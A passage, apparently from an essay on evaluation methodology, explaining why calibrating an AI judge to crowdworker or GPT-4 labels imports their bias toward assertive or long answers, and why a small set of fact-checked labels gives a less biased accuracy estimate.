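Calibrating to the crowdworkers' labels would put the assertive answers 5 points ahead, although by the researchers' count they were 12 points behind. Separate estimates for each style would not help, because the crowdworkers' errors differ between the styles in the same way as a biased judge's would. If the judge was already more accurate than the crowdworkers, which is possible, the correction would make its scores worse.

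Labels from another AI model have the same problem. Morandi's experiment used GPT-4's scores as the "true" scores in place of human ratings. The simulated judge's average was 0.71 points above GPT-4's on a five-point scale, and both corrections brought it to within 0.08. This tests the mathematics well, but a judge calibrated this way also picks up any bias GPT-4 has toward long or confident answers.

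A score meant to measure accuracy needs labels from tests, known answers or people who check the facts. A few of these labels can give a more accurate estimate than many quick opinions. An estimate for assertive answers based on 10,000 crowdworker labels would have a standard error of about 0.15 points but would be wrong by 22 points. An estimate based on 100 labels from people who had checked every claim correctly would have a standard error of about 4 points and no bias from tone.
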